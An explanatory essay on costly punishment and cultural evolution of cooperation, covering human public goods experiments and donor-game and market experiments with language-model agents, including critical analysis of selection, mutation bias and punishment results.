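# Costly punishment and cultural evolution of cooperation among language-model agents

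## The games, the cost of punishing and the idea of cultural evolution

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own resources to reduce someone else's. Economists and biologists have long studied it in people because it may help explain how groups of strangers keep cooperating when each member could gain by shirking. More recently, researchers have run the same experiments with language models. They give a model a role in a game and ask it each round how much to contribute, whom to help or whom to fine. Some also pass the players' strategies on to a new generation and track whether cooperation grows or dies out. This kind of change, in which players pick up ideas from one another, is called cultural evolution.

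### Language-model agents

A language-model agent, in these experiments, is a language model that receives a role, rules and a history as text and repeatedly chooses actions. No training takes place during the game. Everything the agent knows about the game is in the prompt, which the experimenter's program rebuilds before each decision. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, use three kinds of prompt. A system prompt contains the rules and the goal of holding as many units as possible after the final round. A strategy prompt asks the agent for a general plan before play begins. Before each decision about how much to give, a donation prompt supplies the round number, the other player's name, resources and past conduct, the agent's own resources and its plan. The agent replies with an amount, and the program updates the accounts.

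People in a laboratory play for money, but an agent's units are just numbers in a text. They affect its choices only through the prompt and the model's training, so the wording of the goal is part of the experiment. If an agent told to maximise its own total gives units away, it may have worked out that giving will increase its total in the long run, or its training may have left it with a habit of generosity that overrides the instruction, and the action looks the same in both cases.

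### The public goods game

In a public goods game each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put in a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it out equally, including to players who put nothing in. The economists Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of player *i* in one round as

payoff of *i* = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *a* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

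where *y* is the endowment, *g*ᵢ is the player's own contribution, *n* is the number of players and *a* is the marginal per-capita return, meaning what one unit in the pool pays back to each player. The game is a dilemma when *a* is below 1 but *n* times *a* is above 1. A token put in the pool then costs the contributor 1 and brings back only *a*, so keeping it pays better whatever the others do. The group as a whole gets *n* times *a* for the same token, and earns most when everybody contributes everything.

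Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, which is equivalent to multiplying the pool by 1.6 and dividing it by four. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014) work out the payoffs in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of stress hormones that borrowed these numbers. If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player free-rides by keeping all 20, the pool holds 60 and each player receives 24 from it, so the free-rider ends up with 44. Compared with full contribution, the free-rider gains 12 tokens and each of the other three loses 8.

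These amounts depend on the return. Sigmund's review *Punish or perish?* (2007) uses a game with six players and a pool that the experimenter triples, which gives a return of 0.5. The closer the return is to 1, the less a player gives up by contributing, so contribution rates from games with different returns are not directly comparable.

Costly punishment adds a second stage. The players learn what each of the others contributed and can then spend tokens to take tokens away from them. Nobody pockets the fine. In Pfattheicher and Keller's version, one punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target. Four points remove 12 tokens, exactly what the free-rider gained, and leave 32. The group must therefore assign more than four points before free-riding becomes the worse choice. Six points are convenient for an example because they divide evenly:

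| One round, four players | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not punish | Free-rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | – | 32 | – | 128 |
| One free-rides, nobody punishes | – | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One free-rides, three contributors assign 2 points each | 22 | – | 26 | 92 |
| One free-rides, two contributors assign 3 points each | 21 | 24 | 26 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | – | 20 | 80 |

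Six punishment points cost the group 24 tokens, since the punishers spend 6 and the free-rider loses 18. If the free-rider contributes from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens per round than before and recovers the loss in two rounds. If the free-rider does not change, the group does not recover the tokens.

The punished free-rider still finishes ahead of the punishers, with 26 tokens against 22. The fine is enough to deter a player who compares 26 with the 32 tokens that contributing would have earned, but not enough in a population where newcomers copy whoever earned most, since they would copy the free-rider. To leave the free-rider with less than any of them, the three contributors need to assign eight punishment points (three, three and two), which leaves the free-rider with 20 tokens and each contributor with 21 or 22. A fine that works on players who reason about consequences may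 therefore fail in a population that learns by imitation.

### Second-order free-riding

In the fourth row of the table, two contributors do all the punishing and drop to 21 tokens, while the third keeps 24. If the free-rider starts contributing, all three benefit equally. The contributor who doesn't punish is a second-order free-rider, a player who contributes but leaves the cost of punishing to others. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, describe the system of sanctions as itself a public good, open to the same exploitation as a forest or a pasture. In their model, a contributor who punishes earns less than a non-punishing contributor in the same group by exactly the cost of punishing, and the two earn the same only when there is nobody to punish.

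Sigmund extends this argument to a whole population and finds that punishers lose out whether they start as a minority or a majority. A few punishers among many free-riders must impose so many fines that the expense ruins them, while each free-rider loses little. A population made up mostly of punishers keeps free-riders out at first. But contributors who do not punish earn as much as punishers when there are no free-riders, so they can spread by chance. Whenever a free-rider does appear, they earn slightly more than punishers because they avoid the cost of imposing a fine. Eventually too few punishers remain to keep free-riders out, free-riders return, and both kinds of contributor disappear. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) report in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* that researchers widely believe second-order free-riders are one of the biggest obstacles to the evolutionary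 stability of punishment.

An obvious remedy is a metanorm, a norm that calls for punishing those who fail to punish violators. Sigmund objects that this only moves the problem up a level, to players who punish free-riders but not those who fail to punish them, and adds that experiments had found no evidence of such higher-order punishment in people. He has more hope for models in which players may opt out of the game, because punishers can then become established even when they start out few. Laboratory experiments have also let people choose between groups with and without punishment. In Chen and colleagues' model, chance determines which contributors have to punish in each round. If the fine and the probability of having to punish are both high enough, a well-mixed population has two stable end states, full cooperation and full defection, and the initial share of cooperators determines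 which one it reaches.

Punishment is not inherently tied to cooperation. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* points to theoretical models, including Boyd and Richerson's, in which punishment can maintain any group norm, even a harmful one.

### What people do

Under the standard economic assumption that all players care only about their own tokens and know this of each other, nobody should contribute or punish. In the last round, fining someone costs the punisher tokens and brings no benefit, so nobody punishes. Without the threat of a fine, nobody contributes either. Players can foresee this in the round before, so the same reasoning applies there and in every earlier round.

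Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments without punishment, in which players began by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of their endowment. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the rest gave close to nothing. This decline is as robust a finding as the high initial contributions. Fehr and Gächter attribute it to a mix of selfish players and players who cooperate as long as the rest do. In their view, without a way to discipline the selfish players, the conditional cooperators can only stop contributing too.

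Their own experiment, in Zurich in early 1996, gave 112 students the means to discipline them. Every participant played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in one order or the other, and knew that each part would last exactly ten rounds. In the "Partner" sessions the same four people stayed together throughout. In the "Stranger" sessions the experimenters reshuffled the participants into new groups of four every round. Even Partners could not trace a particular person's contributions from one round to the next, because the screen listed the other three in random order, so nobody could build up an individual reputation. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

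| | Without punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, final round | With punishment, all rounds | With punishment, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the Partners contributed all 20 tokens. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced the punishment stage and fell as soon as they removed it, which suggests that many players anticipated the fines. When Partners were fined for contributing less than their full endowment, they contributed more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. The further players fell below the others' average contribution, the more punishment points they received. Players who gave more than the average received few points, although antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who contribute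 as much as they do or more, may be common in other cultures.

Higher contributions did not immediately bring higher earnings. In a longer working paper under the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put the initial loss at roughly 40 per cent of what groups earned without punishment. Partners were better off with punishment from the fourth round onward and Strangers only in the last two rounds. By the end, the gains were about 20 and 10 per cent respectively. A much shorter game would have shown the same willingness to contribute but a net loss. Among language-model agents too, contributions can rise while punishment lowers the population's net earnings.

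In that experiment, each punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings from the round, and the cost to the punisher rose steeply, from 1 token for one point to 4 for three points and 30 for ten. In the running example, three contributors could deter the free-rider by assigning one point each, which would cut the free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8 at a total cost of 3 tokens. One contributor acting alone would pay 4 tokens for the same result. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, treat the scheme as roughly equivalent to a 1-to-3 price, the fixed price in Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, published in 2002.

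The second experiment ensured that if a punisher turned a free-rider into a contributor, only other people would benefit. Players went through six rounds without punishment and six with it, in new groups each time, and knew that they would never meet the same person twice. Sigmund reports that average contributions without punishment started slightly above half of the endowment and then fell, while those with punishment started close to 60 per cent and rose. He says contributions with punishment eventually reach almost 100 per cent whether or not groups stay together. That fits the Partners in the first experiment, but the Strangers in that experiment levelled off at about 60 per cent.

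Pfattheicher and Keller's 182 volunteers, all men, played six rounds on similar terms. Three quarters of them punished someone who had contributed less at least once. But they spent only about 7 tokens each on punishment over the whole session, compared with the 78 they put into the pool.

Fehr and Gächter attribute people's willingness to pay to reform a stranger, for the benefit of other strangers, to anger. In a questionnaire for the working paper, they asked people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs when the others had given between 14 and 18. Respondents rated their negative feelings at 5.7 on average, on a scale that ended at 7. It is unclear what would take the place of anger in a language model. The text that models learn from contains many examples of people resenting cheats, and very likely the published results of these experiments, so an agent that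 fines free-riders may be reproducing a familiar pattern rather than responding to the game's incentives.

### Refusing to help

A player can also sanction a free-rider by withholding help instead of paying for a fine. Sigmund reviews an experiment that combined fines with withheld help. After each round of a public goods game with punishment, the players had several rounds in which they could help one another or refuse to help those who had not contributed. They still used fines, but less often and with better targeting, and contributions rose considerably more than with fines alone.

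The helping rounds are a form of the donor game. In each round, one player in a pair, the donor, may give up an amount *c* of resources so that the other receives a larger amount *b*. Everyone does well when everyone gives, but any single player does even better by receiving and never giving. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up.

If two players never meet again, the recipient cannot return the favour, so any help the giver gets later must come from someone else. In indirect reciprocity, a player helps because a reputation for helping brings help from third parties later. This works only if others can observe what the player did or hear about it accurately.

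The simplest way to keep track is an image score. As Vallinder and Hughes summarise the model that Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998, a player's score goes up after giving and down after refusing, and donors give only to recipients whose score is above some threshold. A player who never gives saves *c* each time, but loses *b* whenever the next donor knows the score. If donors know it with probability *q*, refusing everyone stops paying when

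*q* × *b* > *c*.

If the benefit is twice the cost, donors have to know the recipient's score more than half the time. That condition is easy to meet in an experiment where every donor's prompt includes something about the recipient's record.

Image scoring is vulnerable to players who give to everyone. When all the others follow the image-scoring rule, everybody gives, and unconditional givers earn exactly as much as the players who check scores, so nothing keeps their numbers down. Once there are enough of them, a player who never gives can profit from their donations, and cooperation breaks down. Unconditional givers are the donor game's second-order free-riders because they give but leave it to others to refuse the selfish.

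Image scoring also penalizes players who refuse to give to non-givers. Suppose Ann, who has always given, is paired with Dan, who never has. If she refuses him, her score falls just as his did, because the score counts only whether a player gave. The next donor may then mistake her for a player like Dan, so she would be safer giving to him.

Later models fix this by making the judgment of a donor's action depend on the recipient's standing. Vallinder and Hughes cite Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) for the central result that, when reputations can only be good or bad, eight types of norm can keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, a good player should refuse to give to a bad one, and stays good after refusing. Ann therefore keeps her standing when she refuses Dan, and Dan receives nothing. Giving to Dan would break the norm, so even players who would rather give to everyone now have a reason to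 refuse him.

This requires more information than image scoring does. A donor who meets Ann has to know that she refused somebody, whom she refused, and what that person's standing was at the time. People may learn this through gossip, though less reliably in large populations or sparse networks. Whether language-model agents have this information depends on what the experimenter's program includes in the prompt. An agent that learns only that its recipient gave nothing last time cannot tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, however well it reasons, so a failure to cooperate in such a set-up may be weak evidence about the model.

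### Culture in a prompt

Nobody designed norms like these for early humans, and Vallinder and Hughes chose not to build a reputation rule into their agents because they wanted to see whether one would emerge. They use "culture" to mean any socially transmitted information that can affect behaviour. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, they give three conditions under which culture evolves: ideas or behaviour must vary, the ideas must pass from one individual to another, and some ideas must be more likely to spread than others.

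Text in a prompt can meet the conditions of variation, transmission and selection. Strategies vary because of sampling, so the same model writes different ones when asked several times. The program transmits strategies by placing those of surviving agents in the prompt that asks a new agent to write its own. The experimenter chooses the selection rule. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the half of the agents with the most resources goes on to the next generation, and the program discards the rest. The model's parameters don't change between generations, so changes can accumulate only in the text of the strategies.

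Vallinder and Hughes argue that agents in real use will meet the conditions too. Companies release new models and users write different prompts, which creates variety. Instructions and habits pass from earlier agents to later ones, and people drop the agents that serve them badly. The comparison is loose in places. Vallinder and Hughes call the clean boundary between generations highly idealised. The program also ranks agents by how many units they took from each other, which is not quite how users choose between assistants.

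Genes are copied with few errors, and those errors are undirected, whereas culturally transmitted ideas can change a lot in a single step, and an intelligent agent may redesign them on purpose. In these experiments, the language model does the redesigning when it receives the survivors' strategies and writes a new one. If a model tended to make each new strategy a little more generous than the ones it was given, donations would rise from generation to generation even if the program discarded agents at random. This tendency is called mutation bias, a shift in one direction that happens whether or not selection favours it. It produces much the same rising curve of donations as selection does.

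## A donor game played over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes had populations of twelve agents play a donor game for ten generations. After each generation, the richer half survived and six newcomers replaced the rest. Every agent in a population was a copy of the same model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, giving rose over the generations among the Claude agents, showed no steady trend among the Gemini agents and fell among the GPT-4o agents. All three models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful for seeing how cooperation can build up or break down when agents inherit only text.

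### How a generation works

Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the program pairs up the twelve agents, with a donor and a recipient in each pair. The donor gives up as much as it likes and the recipient gets double. Roles alternate, so over 12 rounds an agent gives six times and receives six times. Vallinder and Hughes keep the number of rounds secret, which stops agents from reasoning backwards from a last round in which giving is pointless. But they do tell agents in the system prompt that the best-performing half will survive. This is in tension with the instruction to finish with as many units as possible. Generosity may be worthwhile for an agent that wants a high total, but an agent that wants a high rank has to consider that every gift makes a rival richer by twice the amount.

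Before deciding, the donor sees a short trace of past donations. It shows what share of its units the recipient gave when it was last a donor, and to whom. It also shows what that partner had given one round earlier, and what the partner's own partner had given the round before that. In a sample prompt for round 4, the recipient had given 60 per cent in round 3, its partner had given 50 per cent in round 2, and that agent's own partner had given 50 per cent in round 1. Vallinder and Hughes chose this chain as the least information that would let a donor tell a justified refusal, like Ann's refusal of the free-rider Dan, from a selfish one. The models they tried informally could not use a full history.

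Each agent's strategy is a single sentence. In the first generation, agents write their strategies from the rules alone. From the second generation on, each newcomer first reads the survivors' strategies and final scores, along with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of its own. Newcomers must therefore change something, even if a survivor already has the best strategy. Survivors keep their strategies.

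If everybody gave the same share, the agents who received in the final round would end up richer than those who gave. To correct for this, each generation plays the game twice, starting afresh the second time, so that every agent receives in the final round of exactly one game. The program then ranks the agents by their average over the two games.

Vallinder and Hughes also write that no agent ever faces someone it has met before, which would rule out returning a favour directly. This cannot be literally true, because an agent plays 12 rounds and can meet only six of the 11 other agents. Roles alternate, so agents who give in odd rounds can meet only those who give in even rounds. The pairing can at best ensure that nobody gives to the same recipient twice. The error probably matters little, because the sample prompt for donors contains no record of what the recipient once did for them, so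 an agent would not know that it was facing an earlier benefactor.

### What the scores measure

The measure of cooperation is the average number of units per agent after the final round. If nobody gives anything, it stays at 10. To find the maximum, suppose that every donor gives everything. In round 1 the donor hands over 10 units, the recipient gets 20 and now holds 30, and the donor holds nothing. In round 2 the agent with 30 is the donor. It gives them all to an agent with nothing, who then holds 60. The amount doubles in each later round, so after round 12 each agent that has just received holds

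30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units.

The other half of the agents hold nothing at that moment, which makes the average 30,720.

Between these extremes the score is a very uneven gauge of generosity, because units multiply from round to round. If every donor always gave the same share of what it held, a population would finish with these averages:

| Share given in every round | Average units after round 12 |
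|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Going from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies the score by almost 14, so moderate differences in behaviour can produce large gaps between models on this scale.

### Results for the three models

In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with Vallinder and Hughes on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host puts the Claude populations at 3,000 to 5,000 units by the end and the Gemini populations at a few hundred. A short conference version of their paper charts each run separately, and the scale for GPT-4o stops at 40. By the table, these scores correspond to giving roughly three quarters of one's units for Claude, somewhat under half for Gemini and less than a fifth for GPT-4o. The Claude agents ended up about a hundred times richer than the GPT-4o agents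 while giving perhaps four times as large a share.

In the best run of each model, the average share donated changed by +4.35 per cent per generation for Claude, +1.23 for Gemini and −1.65 for GPT-4o. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or percentages of the previous generation's share. At Claude's rate, a population that began by giving 50 per cent would, after nine steps, give about 89 per cent if the figures are percentage points and 73 per cent if they are relative changes. Relative changes fit the scores better, because agents who all gave 89 per cent would average about 12,000 units, and the chart for Claude goes up to 6,000.

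Results sometimes differed among the five runs of each model. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o populations, though it was already low. In several Gemini populations, it rose for a few generations and then fell sharply. It rose sharply in three of the Claude populations but not in the other two.

Vallinder and Hughes looked to the first generation to explain why some runs failed and others succeeded. Agents in that generation donated an average of 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. They suggest that a population whose initial cooperation falls below some threshold will end in mutual defection.

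That may be right, but five runs are weak evidence for it. The higher first-generation average of the two failed runs was only three percentage points below the lowest average among the successful runs. Even if the first generation had no effect on later ones, the two failed runs would have the two lowest averages one time in ten. The averages also cover the whole first generation, so they reflect how the agents reacted to one another as well as how generously they began. More runs would settle the question cheaply, since a Claude run cost $10.21 at the time. Vallinder and Hughes ran Claude ten more times with the same settings and charted the results, but they don't give first-generation donations for those runs.

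### What the evolved strategies do

The strategies grew longer in all three models, and Claude's grew most. A first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40 per cent in round 1 and then the plain average of the three donations in the trace, within a range of 10 to 70 per cent. A tenth-generation agent from the same model opened with 62 per cent and then took a weighted average of the trace, with 76 per cent of the weight on the recipient's own last donation, 19 per cent on the partner's and 5 per cent on the one before. It added 19 percentage points to this average and capped the total at 89 per cent. It used a separate, harsher formula for recipients who had given less than 24 per cent.

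Two of these changes matter a good deal, and the first is the added 19 points. If everybody follows the first-generation rule, a population that starts at 40 per cent stays there, because each donor gives the average it sees. Under the tenth-generation rule, each donor gives more than it has seen, so the population reaches the cap within a few rounds.

The other is the weight on the recipient's own conduct, which determines whether an agent gets back more than it gives. Suppose an agent gives one unit more than it otherwise would, and the next donor it meets is about as rich as it is. Under the first-generation rule, a third of that unit comes back, doubled to 0.67 units. Under the tenth-generation rule, the agent gets back 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 units. At a multiplier of 2, the weight has to exceed one half for the agent to gain. This condition has the same form as the one for image scoring, with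 the weight in place of the probability that donors know the score. The next donor is usually somewhat richer, because the whole population is getting richer, but at first-generation donation levels this doesn't raise the return from 0.67 to above 1.

Two more Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print from each of the two generations show the same shift. Both early strategies weigh the three donations equally, while the late ones put 90 and 85 per cent of the weight on the recipient's recent or immediate conduct. In a population that follows rules like the late ones, an agent that gives more can expect to finish with more, so selection should begin to favour givers. Six printed sentences are too little evidence that this happened throughout the population, and agents may also have applied their formulas loosely. But this is one concrete way that rewriting strategies could have made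 cooperation profitable.

GPT-4o's strategies show how a population can get stuck at low donations. One first-generation agent opened with 20 per cent, planning to give 10 points more to recipients who had donated over half of their units and 10 points less to the others. If every agent opens with 20 per cent, none qualifies for the increase and all drop to 10. By the tenth generation, a GPT-4o agent opened with 6 per cent, added a bonus of 7 points if any donor in the chain had given more than 50 per cent, and limited its own donations to 42 per cent. If everyone used this rule, no donation would be large enough to trigger the bonus. An agent who gave just over half would give up about 44 points more than usual and gain at most 7 points from the next donor, or 14 after doubling.

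Gemini's strategies contain almost no numbers. A typical sentence from the tenth generation calls for a moderate donation, adjusted for the recipient's conduct, with a "dynamic forgiveness factor". The model has to interpret "moderate" each time it acts as donor, so little of what one generation learned about amounts can reach the next.

Some of the added complexity has no effect. Claude's tenth-generation rule calls for larger donations in the final 14 per cent of rounds, but agents never learn how many rounds there are. Another Claude strategy specifies what to do after round 15, although the game has only 12 rounds. Such clauses can survive because they are harmless and are passed on in the same sentence as the useful parts.

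None of the printed Claude strategies contains the rule that theorists consider necessary for stable indirect reciprocity, that a donor should not lose standing for refusing a bad recipient. In the earlier example, Ann gave nothing to Dan. Under the harsher formula of the tenth-generation agent above, her next donor gives her 25 per cent, exactly what it would give Dan. The ordinary formula also counts a partner's low donation against the recipient: someone whose partner had given nothing receives 15 points less than someone whose partner had given 80 per cent, when the norm requires the opposite. Hughes reports on The Cognitive Revolution that in preliminary tests, too, Claude agents seemed to punish a recipient equally whether it had withheld a donation as a sanction or out of selfishness.

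This may be a limit of that model. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), which asks models to assess donors, finds that most of the model families tested are moving away from plain image scoring, towards a norm under which cooperation does better when reputations are public. A model that judges donors this way might write different strategies, though judging a described donor is easier than writing a rule and then playing by it.

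### Generous founders, selection or mutation bias

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for the growth in the Claude populations. One is initial generosity. Claude's agents started out more generous, which may have led the agents reacting to them to give more, but Gemini's agents started out almost as generous and showed much less growth.

Selection is another possible explanation. If a population punishes free-riders by giving them less, generous agents should end up in the surviving half more often. Survivors were more generous than discarded agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Chance would produce about five in ten. The GPT-4o result suggests that free-riders had an advantage there, but the Claude result is little evidence that the population reliably rewarded givers. The full paper calls the effect quite weak, but the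 conference version by Vallinder and Hughes omits this caveat and reports that more generous Claude agents are more likely to survive.

The remaining explanation is mutation bias. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call this observation anecdotal and acknowledge that their design can't rule out mutation bias. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and add a condition without selection to their own experiment.

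Mutation bias and selection could also have worked together. If newcomers tended to put more weight on the recipient's last donation, generosity would become advantageous once enough of them did so, and selection could then make it more common.

### Changing the multiplier and the trace

Vallinder and Hughes repeated the experiment with donations multiplied by 1.5 and by 3 instead of 2. With both multipliers, giving still rose among Claude agents, barely changed among Gemini agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. This is a little surprising, since the multiplier determines how strongly donors must respond to past conduct for generosity to benefit the giver. The weight they put on the recipient's last donation has to exceed about two thirds at a multiplier of 1.5, but only one third at 3. If the agents had been adjusting closely to their incentives, GPT-4o populations should have found it easier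 to cooperate at the higher multiplier. The result fits better with agents following habits specific to their underlying model.

Shortening the trace had more effect. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, and not those of earlier partners, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents, and the modest gains among the Gemini agents disappeared. The longer trace evidently helped, perhaps by letting donors recognise justified refusals, which is why Vallinder and Hughes included it. But it also gave donors two more samples of how generous the population was, which they could use to match the typical donation without judging whether a refusal was justified. The printed formulas average the three donations, which suggests the second use.

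Vallinder also tried informal changes to the prompt, which he describes on The Cognitive Revolution. GPT-4o agents cooperated when he explicitly told them to, but a milder hint that others would repay cooperation made surprisingly little difference. Assigning all agents the same personality profile, chosen to favour cooperation, had a strong effect on how much they gave. So it is fairly easy to make GPT-4o agents generous by instruction, but, unlike in the Claude populations, giving did not increase over the generations in any of these trials.

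### Adding a fine

In another version of the experiment, the donor can punish as well as give, spending *x* units to remove 2*x* from the recipient. This rate is slightly worse for the punisher than the 1-to-3 rate common in experiments with people. The donor can also sanction a free-rider without spending any units, since giving nothing lets the donor keep its own units and denies the recipient twice as many. Punishment is therefore worth considering only if refusing to give isn't severe enough.

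With this option the average final resources of the Claude populations rose, those of the Gemini populations dropped substantially, and those of the GPT-4o populations changed little. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can use costly punishment to achieve higher scores and that the other two cannot. The punishment rates make the part about Claude hard to accept as it stands. Six pairs, 12 rounds, two games, ten generations and five runs come to 7,200 encounters per model:

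| Model | Encounters with punishment | Approximate number out of 7,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | 119 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | 1,029 |

Frequent fines and compounding explain Gemini's losses. One encounter in seven involved a fine, which is nearly one per round in a group of twelve. Each fine destroys three units for every one that the punisher spends, and because wealth compounds, the loss from an early fine grows over later rounds. In a population that gives 40 per cent in every round, a fine of 5 units in round 2 removes 15 units at once. By round 12, the group has about 165 units less than it would have had, a loss of 8 per cent. Gemini agents would have had to become much more generous to make up for this, and they did not.

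Claude's four fines can't have done much directly, since at least 46 of its 50 generations had none. If punishment raised the scores, it must have done so as a threat. A threat that works seldom has to be carried out, and this one seems to have worked on Fehr and Gächter's participants from the start. But those participants had good reason to expect fines, whereas almost no Claude agent imposed any. With so few fines, survivors also had little to learn from and pass on.

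Along with the punishment option, Vallinder and Hughes added the sentence "Bear in mind that others may punish you too" to the agents' prompt. For the agents, the threat consists of that sentence and the rule before it. It might have led them to calculate the risk of a fine. It might also have made the game resemble stories and experiments in the training data in which people behave well when others are watching. Both explanations predict the same choices. One could begin to separate them by keeping the rule and removing the reminder, or by adding a sentence of similar tone unrelated to fines. Vallinder and Hughes report no such comparison. They also do not report first-generation donations in the punishment runs, which should show any effect of the wording before selection takes place.

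Chance could also explain why Claude did better with fines. Three of five Claude runs took off without fines, and more did with them. Even if all five had taken off with fines, a difference at least that large in the same direction would occur more than one time in five if the option to fine had no effect. Since a run that takes off earns many times as much as one that doesn't, one or two lucky starts can raise the average of five considerably. The Claude result is therefore compatible with a deterrent effect but is weak evidence for one. The Gemini result, which rests on about a thousand fines, is much firmer evidence that access to punishment can make a population poorer.

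### How far the results reach

The most obvious weakness is the small number of runs, which is hardest to excuse for Gemini, since a run cost only 9 cents. Another is that every population contained only one model, whereas outside the laboratory agents from different companies would meet. On The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder described one trial of a mixed population, with four agents of each model in the first generation and two newcomers of each in every later one. This population scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o did alone, and its score declined a little over time. He thought that the GPT-4o agents at first profited from the generosity of the others, who then learned to give less. He expected that one or two GPT-4o agents would fare badly in an established Claude population, but he had not tried it. If the trial is representative, the makeup of the first generation may matter more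 than the presence of some cooperative agents.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that the experimenter gives the agents both a world and a goal, in this case maximising units, so the outcomes follow largely from the payoffs. On this view, the experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm when somebody gives them something to care about, but leaves open which norms they would form by themselves. The objection is fair about the agents' goal, but the payoffs can't explain the differences in outcome. All three models had the same rules and the same goal, yet one population ended up giving away most of its wealth while another hoarded it. Runs of the same model also diverged. The differences between the three models come from how they respond to the instruction, including how far they obey it.

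Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they tested only one game and did not search widely for better prompts. One model's training data may also cover the donor game more than another's. They present the experiment as a starting point for a benchmark and published the code so that others could test newer models.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to one is CakeCrusher's *cultural_evolution*, a public code repository that rebuilds the experiment with OpenAI's software. It shows charts from a single run with the original settings and doesn't identify the model. Two papers from 2026 address related questions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* keeps the donations and adds gossip, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* extends research on the evolution of cooperation to newer models from several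 providers.

Results from other games suggest that it would be risky to assume the old ranking still holds. According to *CoopEval* (2026), recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, with or without step-by-step reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models across ten games that involve cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 72 per cent of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 40 per cent. Because Claude models can differ this much, a rerun of the donor game would have to include several of them to support a general claim about how Claude behaves in it.

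## How to tell an evolved norm from a bias in the model

Selection and mutation bias can raise the average donation by the same amount. Suppose the program discards agents at random, but newcomers give 6 percentage points more than the survivors whose strategies they read. Newcomers make up half of each generation, so the average rises by 3 points each time, from 50 per cent in the first generation to 77 per cent in the tenth. If newcomers instead copy faithfully, but survivors give 3 points more than the average of their generation, the average also rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

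Rewriting alone can change a text a great deal. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step a model rephrased the text, continued it or took inspiration from it, and nobody selected among the results. Texts with different starting points still drifted towards similar values of properties such as toxicity, and looser instructions made the pull stronger. To measure it, Perez and colleagues fit a straight line,

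final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is close to 0, the end of the chain hardly depends on its beginning. They call *I* / (1 − *s*), the value that the chain leaves unchanged, an attractor. Vallinder and Hughes told newcomers to modify the survivors' advice, which is a fairly loose instruction.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such a pull. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises a proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners, who combine what they observe with prior expectations, ends up reflecting those expectations whatever the first learner sees. Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors in the human sense. But if something similar holds for the models, a mutation bias could pull donations towards a preferred level from either direction. A model that prefers to donate 75 per cent would raise the average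 of a population that gives 50 and lower that of one that gives 90. Donations that rise and then level off are therefore not a sign of selection either.

### A market with a neutral condition

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this drift separately. Each population has 20 agents that run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents get the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers are free, but each output token (a word or piece of a word) costs 1 unit. At the start, the average agent loses a little over 200 units a round in either market.

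Agents go bankrupt when their balance falls below zero. To replace each one, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random and has Claude rewrite its system prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model is told the payment rule or how well anyone did, so they cannot plan for the market. Donor-game agents, by contrast, are told the rules and that the richer half survives.

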